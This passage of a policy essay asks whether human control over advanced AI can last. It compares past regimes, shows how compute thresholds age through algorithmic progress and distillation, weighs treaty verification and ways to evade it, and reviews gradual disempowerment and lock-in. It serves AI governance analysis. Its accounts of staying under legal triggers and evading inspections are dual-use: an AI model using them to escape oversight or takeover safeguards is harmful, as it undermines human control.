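Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 began with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign and its popular motion in parliament. Competition between the parties also helped the campaign. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition Conservatives, called for a climate bill in 2006, and the Labour government didn't want to look less green than he did. Only a handful of MPs voted against the bill in the Commons.

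The act commits the government to a target for 2050, originally an 80 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels. Ministers must also cap total emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the caps and tells parliament every year whether the country is on course, and the government must reply. In 2019 parliament raised the target to net zero (removing as much greenhouse gas as the country emits) by approving a short order instead of passing a new act.

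The act is cleverly designed. It sets the result and leaves ministers free to choose the method, so it didn't go out of date when wind power became cheap. It also placed its duties on the government rather than on companies, so industry had less reason to oppose it in 2008, and campaigners could later hold ministers to those duties in court. In 2022 Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned for the act, and two other groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plan for reaching its targets was unlawful. In 2024 the same groups won again over the replacement plan. By then wind farm developers also had a strong interest in keeping the targets.

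Britain has met its first three five-year limits, but the act was only part of the reason. The 2008 recession also cut emissions, and European pollution rules and a carbon tax helped close coal power stations. Still, the act kept emissions on ministers' agenda through several changes of prime minister, including when voters were thinking about other things.

In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had once competed to support the act, promised to repeal it if they won power, blaming it for high energy costs. This looks like Downs's third stage, in which people discover what a solution costs, but it came 17 years after the act passed. A law may be most at risk in its first decade, but one whose biggest costs come later can meet its most serious opposition after that. An AI law that applied strict limits only to models more capable than today's would have the same weakness, since companies and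 their customers would feel its costs just when the limits began to matter.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has been in force for more than 50 years and has nearly 190 members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff.

The ban on biological weapons began with scientists and governments more than with a mass campaign. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, and Nixon did so in 1969. This was a fairly small sacrifice, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for biological ones. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Governments could agree on it quickly because they left out the difficult question of verification.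 A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Meselson, who examined the evidence for them, thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, he led a team to Sverdlovsk, which found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme the same year.

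Meselson was an expert who cared deeply about the treaty, and for years he couldn't tell that its most powerful member was breaking it. Governments tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies could make the same argument about their models.

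The treaty has lasted as a legal text but has been poorly enforced. It may still have done some good. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, and the Soviet programme might have been even larger without the need to hide it. But nobody can measure these benefits, and they offer little assurance to people who think one illegal superintelligence could permanently end human control.

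### The Montreal Protocol

People who want an AI treaty often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. CFC makers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed under the protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs.

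DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had fought regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Once it had invested in substitutes, it had good reason to want CFCs banned everywhere, so that competitors couldn't undercut it by selling them. This was effective policy feedback, because the rule created a market for substitutes, and the companies best placed to fight the rule profited from it instead.

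Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined the treaty. A country that refused to join could lose its supply of the chemicals, so staying out became expensive. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries to switch away from CFCs. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined the treaty.

The members could make the treaty stricter without negotiating a new one. If they couldn't reach consensus on deeper cuts to a chemical already on the list, a two-thirds majority representing enough of the world's consumption could make the cuts binding on every member. Within five years of signing, the members had tightened the rules repeatedly, moving from a requirement to halve CFCs to a requirement to phase them out completely. Under the consensus rule used in the Geneva weapons talks, Russia could have blocked the first of those changes.

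Countries report what they make and trade, and scientists measure the air as a second check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although no country had admitted to making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer is now recovering, though full recovery will take decades. This is the only one of the four cases in which the rule has stayed in law, been enforced, and clearly worked.

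### What famous cases leave out

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is famous because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often such treaties work. Governments responded to scientific warnings about climate change in much the same way, agreeing first to a broad convention and later to binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it.

Patashnik makes a similar point about domestic laws. People think government programmes last forever because they notice Social Security and not the programmes that ended. Suppose 100 campaigns ask for a law and 20 succeed. If 15 of the 20 winners and 60 of the 80 losers had celebrity supporters, the rate is 75 per cent in both groups, and the celebrities may have made no difference. Someone who studied only the winners would see that most had celebrity supporters and might conclude that celebrities helped.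 Freitas-Groff avoids much of this problem by including measures that failed, although he leaves out every campaign that never reached a ballot.

Secret violations, by contrast, can make a treaty look more successful than it is. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was because scientists defected and the Soviet state collapsed. If neither had happened, people might now often cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that succeeded without inspectors. Some other treaties may have good reputations only because nobody has discovered the violations.

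The four cases here are also famous, and none is similar enough to AI to settle what will happen. They are more useful for identifying conditions that helped or hurt a rule, which we can then look for in AI.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Climate Change Act | Biological weapons | Ozone | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure compliance? | Hardly | Yes, from emissions | Hardly | Yes, from trade and the air | Partly, from chips and data centres |
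| Who gains if the rule lasts? | Few powerful groups | Wind developers, the committee | Armies with little use for germs | Makers of substitutes | Auditors, perhaps some AI companies |
| Can a majority tighten it? | No | Yes, in parliament | No | Yes, for listed chemicals | Yes for national laws; no treaty exists |

Powerful states expect advanced AI to give them an advantage. They expect the same of autonomous weapons, and that has hurt the campaign against those weapons more than anything else. Trump has promised to win superintelligence, whereas Nixon gave up a weapon his generals didn't want. Leaders would have less reason to expect an advantage if they accepted Aguirre's argument that the winner of the race would gain nothing. Persuading them may matter more than collecting signatures from another 50 small countries.

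Advanced AI resembles biological weapons in that the same research can serve good and bad purposes, and companies have secrets to protect from inspectors. But a germ laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, while training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. If the countries that control these chips were willing, they could refuse to sell them to countries that stayed outside an agreement, a measure similar to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

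AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a company that hopes to sell a machine that can do any job won't see a narrower tool as a replacement. But if supporters of a ban are right that tools people can control will meet most needs, companies that make such tools might one day lobby for a ban on superintelligence, much as DuPont lobbied for limits on CFCs. In late 2026 the companies with the most money were still trying to build the most general systems they could.

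The Climate Change Act offers a more practical model for a national law, with an independent committee, a yearly report to parliament and duties that campaigners can enforce in court. But AI lacks a good unit of measurement like the Act's tonne of carbon dioxide, which will warm the planet as much in 2050 as it did in 2008. A limit of 10^25 computing operations loses its meaning over time because researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same amount of computation.

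## Can control survive faster technology and weaker human bargaining power?

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a given amount of computation used to train a model. A company can estimate that amount before training starts, so the law can require tests and reports from the first day, before anyone knows what the model can do. But the threshold stays fixed while researchers learn to train more capable models with less computation. A rule can also stop working if the people it protects can no longer make a government enforce it.

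### How a threshold ages

The European Union's trigger is 10^25 operations. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that California, New York, Illinois and a draft federal law use 10^26. Joe Biden's 2023 order introduced the higher figure when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to exceed it by 2030.

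Suppose training a model to attack power grids takes C operations today, and better methods divide this requirement by r every year. After t years, training a model with the same ability takes C / r^t operations. If C is 10^26 and r is 3, then after three years it takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A company could then train the model well below both the American and European triggers without breaking any rule.

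Three was a common estimate in 2024, but it now looks low. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 and an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. These rates give very different results in the power-grid example.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
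|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by measuring how quickly the minimum computation needed to reach each level of ability falls. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, so all these estimates rely on little data.

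The table may also exaggerate the danger from small, secret projects. Ho describes experiments in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If the biggest savings appear only at large scale, a small project would gain less from them than a leading laboratory would.

A developer can avoid much of the computation by using distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. At that rate, a distilled copy of a model that took 10^26 operations to train would need only 3 × 10^24. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed them. Reasoning models also improve by using more computation when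 they answer a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold laws it examined imposes any duty based on that computation.

### Raise the number or lower it?

Thresholds can also cover too many models. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so ordinary products will soon cross a threshold that legislators meant for a few exceptional ones. Their developers will ask for a higher threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. If Europe raised its threshold to 10^26, it would exempt dozens of unremarkable models, but also any dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the new figure.

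As written, European law deals with this fairly well. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. It also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

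Maldonado would have America's federal testing body, CAISI, write a definition based on what models can do and revise it regularly. That definition would stay useful longer than a numerical threshold. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so a law would still need something like a compute threshold for deciding which training runs to watch.

### The models close behind

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can use its abilities without training anything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary ones, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The gap might grow, since *Beijing's AI ambitions are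 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls, a crackdown on distillation and other pressures could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

A law that binds only the leading companies may give everyone else a few months to prepare. Suppose a laboratory discovers in January that its new model can break into hospital systems, and the law limits the model to vetted customers. By August, a gang might be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Hospitals can do a lot in seven months if someone tells them what to fix, but after that the law no longer controls who has the ability to break in.

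Slowing the leaders would use up some of this lead, as it would under Amodei's plan. But followers would probably slow down too, because they learn a good deal from the leaders' models.

### What inspectors could see

An agreement between states could slow the followers as well as the leaders. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses these limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out how governments could verify compliance with such a treaty and how they might lose the chance to do so.

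New advanced chips are the easiest to track because a few factories make virtually all of them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and data centres that large are hard to hide from satellites. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers moved them, and some may be in military sites that no government wants a rival to enter. A state with no secret chips would therefore struggle to prove that it has none.

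Inspectors at a data centre would have to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted use of existing models. Barnett thinks monitoring devices might do this, but they are still at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering by the government that controls the building. If nobody trusted the devices, states could unplug their chips and invite rivals to check that they were off. That would be convincing, but it would also stop people from using AI in ways the treaty allows.

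Developers might also split a training run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends countering this with whistleblowers, chip tracking, forensic accounting and a register of clusters above a certain speed or memory. A well-run secret project might evade any one of these, but it would have to evade all of them at once.

Inspectors would have the most trouble with a finished model. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and a few chips can run them. Barnett says that verifying that every copy has been deleted is an unsolved problem. A treaty could therefore stop a dangerous model from being built much more reliably than it could get rid of one, which is a good reason to agree on a treaty before anyone builds such a model.

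Better training methods would weaken a treaty too. If a run that takes 100,000 chips today needed ten times fewer each year, it would need only 100 after three years, which would fit in one room. Barnett concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months, perhaps by regularly interviewing leading researchers about their work. This would be a serious intrusion, and it would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. However, a treaty would also slow the improvement in methods, by an unknown amount, because it would stop the large training runs that some of the improvement seems to depend on.

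Unlike a government's refusal to allow inspections, the discovery of a better algorithm can't be reversed. Barnett therefore wants states to start tracking chips now, even if they never use the information to stop anything. Tracking would cost far less than a halt. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. This would make inspection easier but give a few companies even more power.

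### What China says it wants

China has publicly endorsed human control of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement provides for inspections or limits which AI systems anyone may train.

The two governments might also mean different things by the phrase. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so control over AI in China includes the state's control over what AI tells people. But a treaty on superintelligence wouldn't need agreement about chatbots. Barnett points out that America and the Soviet Union, despite deep disagreements, accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties.

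Chips are probably a bigger obstacle. The same Chinese initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Barnett wants to keep chip-making in a few places and restrict sales of chip-making equipment so that new chips are easier to count. Chinese officials have good reason to see this as America's existing export controls under another name. China might want reliable access to chips in return for letting inspectors track them, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members civilian nuclear technology.

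### Why governments need their citizens

Even a perfectly verifiable treaty would depend on governments wanting to keep it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation could remove much of the pressure that makes governments serve their citizens. People exert some of that pressure deliberately, for example by voting. The rest exists because states need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of pressure is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

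Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 60 billion from workers and 40 billion from companies. A general strike would be a disaster for it. If AI then does most of the work, the government might raise 10 billion from workers and 190 billion from the companies that own the AI. Its revenue would double, and it could ignore a strike.

A government's other reasons to listen to its citizens could also weaken. Obedient AI would help the government against protesters, just as it would help someone planning a coup. Citizens can challenge a cruel rule in court only if they understand it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will write and interpret laws too complex for people to understand without more AI.

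Humans can lose control without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human commanders may fear a rival that has replaced them. Institutions also influence each other. A company that saves money by automating can spend some of it lobbying for rules that make automation easier.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Many countries rich in natural resources are worse governed than others, partly because rulers who can live off oil have little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine think AI will likewise leave companies and governments with little financial reason to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace more senior staff. Once few people earn much, they argue, a government gets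 no financial return from educating its citizens.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The curse has begun if taxes on AI companies and their customers come to provide a share similar to oil's in those two countries.

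### How strong is each link?

The first step in the argument is that AI will replace most human labour, whereas earlier machines made it more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The share going to employees' pay and benefits, which leaves out the self-employed, has drifted down since about 1970.

A fall in labor's share of income is an expected early sign of the process, but this decline began long before AI could do office work, so it is weak evidence that the process has started. A country that pays about half its income to employees also still depends heavily on them. A much faster fall over several years, together with fewer jobs for young graduates, would be more worrying.

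The next step in the argument, that rulers neglect people they don't need, is often true of oil states but not always. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences mainly by whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts hopeless.

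Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most of them don't work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in democracies are afraid to anger them because they have votes, free time and strong views about their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and judges who would object if a government stopped counting pensioners' votes. That is a fair answer, but it means the danger comes less from people losing their jobs than from automating the work of those who enforce the constitution.

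The argument also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual loss of control share this assumption. If governments limited the pace of AI development or kept people in certain jobs by law, the loss of control might stop partway. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to defeat such laws, so their success depends heavily on whether rival countries adopt them together.

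### Votes, shares and software

The simplest reply is that people will still have votes. Norway found oil after it had become a stable democracy with honest officials, and it used the money well. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had relatively strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that have sound institutions when AI arrives.

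But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own army. Norway is good evidence that voters can control a government with a great deal of unearned money, but weaker evidence that they could control one that didn't need them to do these things. Voters also have to know what their government is doing, and more of their information may come from AI run by the government or a few companies.

People could instead own the machines. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and a similar fund for AI could replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it. A government that pays everyone a dividend can threaten to stop paying it. Shares that people own directly would be somewhat safer, because seizing them might require the government to weaken property laws that also protect the rich. People would have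 to get those shares while they still had the political power to demand them.

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and later to give everyone AI that serves its user. A tenant could use it to find an illegal clause in a lease, and 1,000 tenants could use it to organise in an afternoon. This would help most where people lose because they don't understand the rules or can't find each other, and less against a ministry that has better AI and ignores the courts.

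Drago and Laine's plan to give ordinary people powerful AI also conflicts with treaty verification, which works best if powerful chips sit in a few guarded buildings. People could rent AI from those buildings, but then somebody could cut them off. Drago and Laine hope to avoid choosing between wide access and verification by first strengthening defences against attacks and pandemics, so that ordinary people can safely have powerful AI. If the defences aren't ready in time, governments will have to decide whether wide access or concentrated control is more dangerous.

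Officials may not have long to decide how to regulate AI. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between officials, who learn what rules to write by watching an industry grow, and the industry, which gains political power as it grows. By the time officials know enough, they may be too weak to act. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in America's 2024 elections.

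Callander suggests giving authority over AI to a new independent agency that legislators can't easily overrule. Another option is to stop any one company from combining the things that make an industry powerful in politics, such as money, many employees and a popular message. AI companies may have an unusual weakness because their products replace workers, which leaves them less able than a carmaker to threaten a senator with the loss of 10,000 jobs.

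### When control lasts too long

Protecting an agency from lobbyists may also prevent voters from correcting it. A regime that lasts too long could keep bad rulers or bad values in place permanently, so people may not want control to last, though most of this discussion has assumed they do.

In the past, even the harshest regimes ended. Dictators died, their heirs disagreed with them, and officials stopped believing in the cause. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could remove these causes of change. A ruler could store a detailed account of their goals digitally, keep many copies, and use error correction to stop the data from decaying. AI systems built to serve those goals could run the government and the army without aging or abandoning those goals. If one system began to drift from them,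 the others could restore it from a copy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution like this could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is technically possible, not that it is likely. It would require AI that reliably does what its builders intended, and an institution with no rival strong enough to overthrow it. Better methods for controlling AI would help meet the first condition, and a world authority that controlled all advanced chips might meet the second.

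The philosopher William MacAskill explains in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) why locking in a society's values would be bad even under well-meaning rulers. People accepted slavery for thousands of years, and a society that had locked in its values in 1700 would probably still have it. Present values surely include mistakes that later generations would want to correct. MacAskill therefore wants to keep many moral and political views alive and delay irreversible decisions. He admits this is paradoxical, because a society may have to lock in some rules, such as free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

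A ban on superintelligence has the same paradox. It might keep the future open by preventing a takeover, whether by AI or by whoever commands it. But to enforce a strict treaty, officials would need to know where every powerful chip is and what leading researchers are working on. A government with those surveillance powers could use them against its opponents, and could always justify keeping them by saying that the danger from AI hadn't passed.

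One safeguard is to make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. But a law that must be renewed every five years, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, has only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of lasting 50 years. Such a low chance is alarming if the law bans something that could permanently end human control, but quite reassuring if it lets a minister shut down a company that has broken no rule.

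The ban and the powers used to enforce it don't need to last equally long. A legislature could make the ban hard to repeal while giving inspectors short terms and making emergency powers lapse within months. It could also limit inspectors to chips and training runs, with no authority over what people say or what ordinary software does. Including inspectors from rival countries would also help, since Chinese officials, for example, would be there to see an American president misuse the system.
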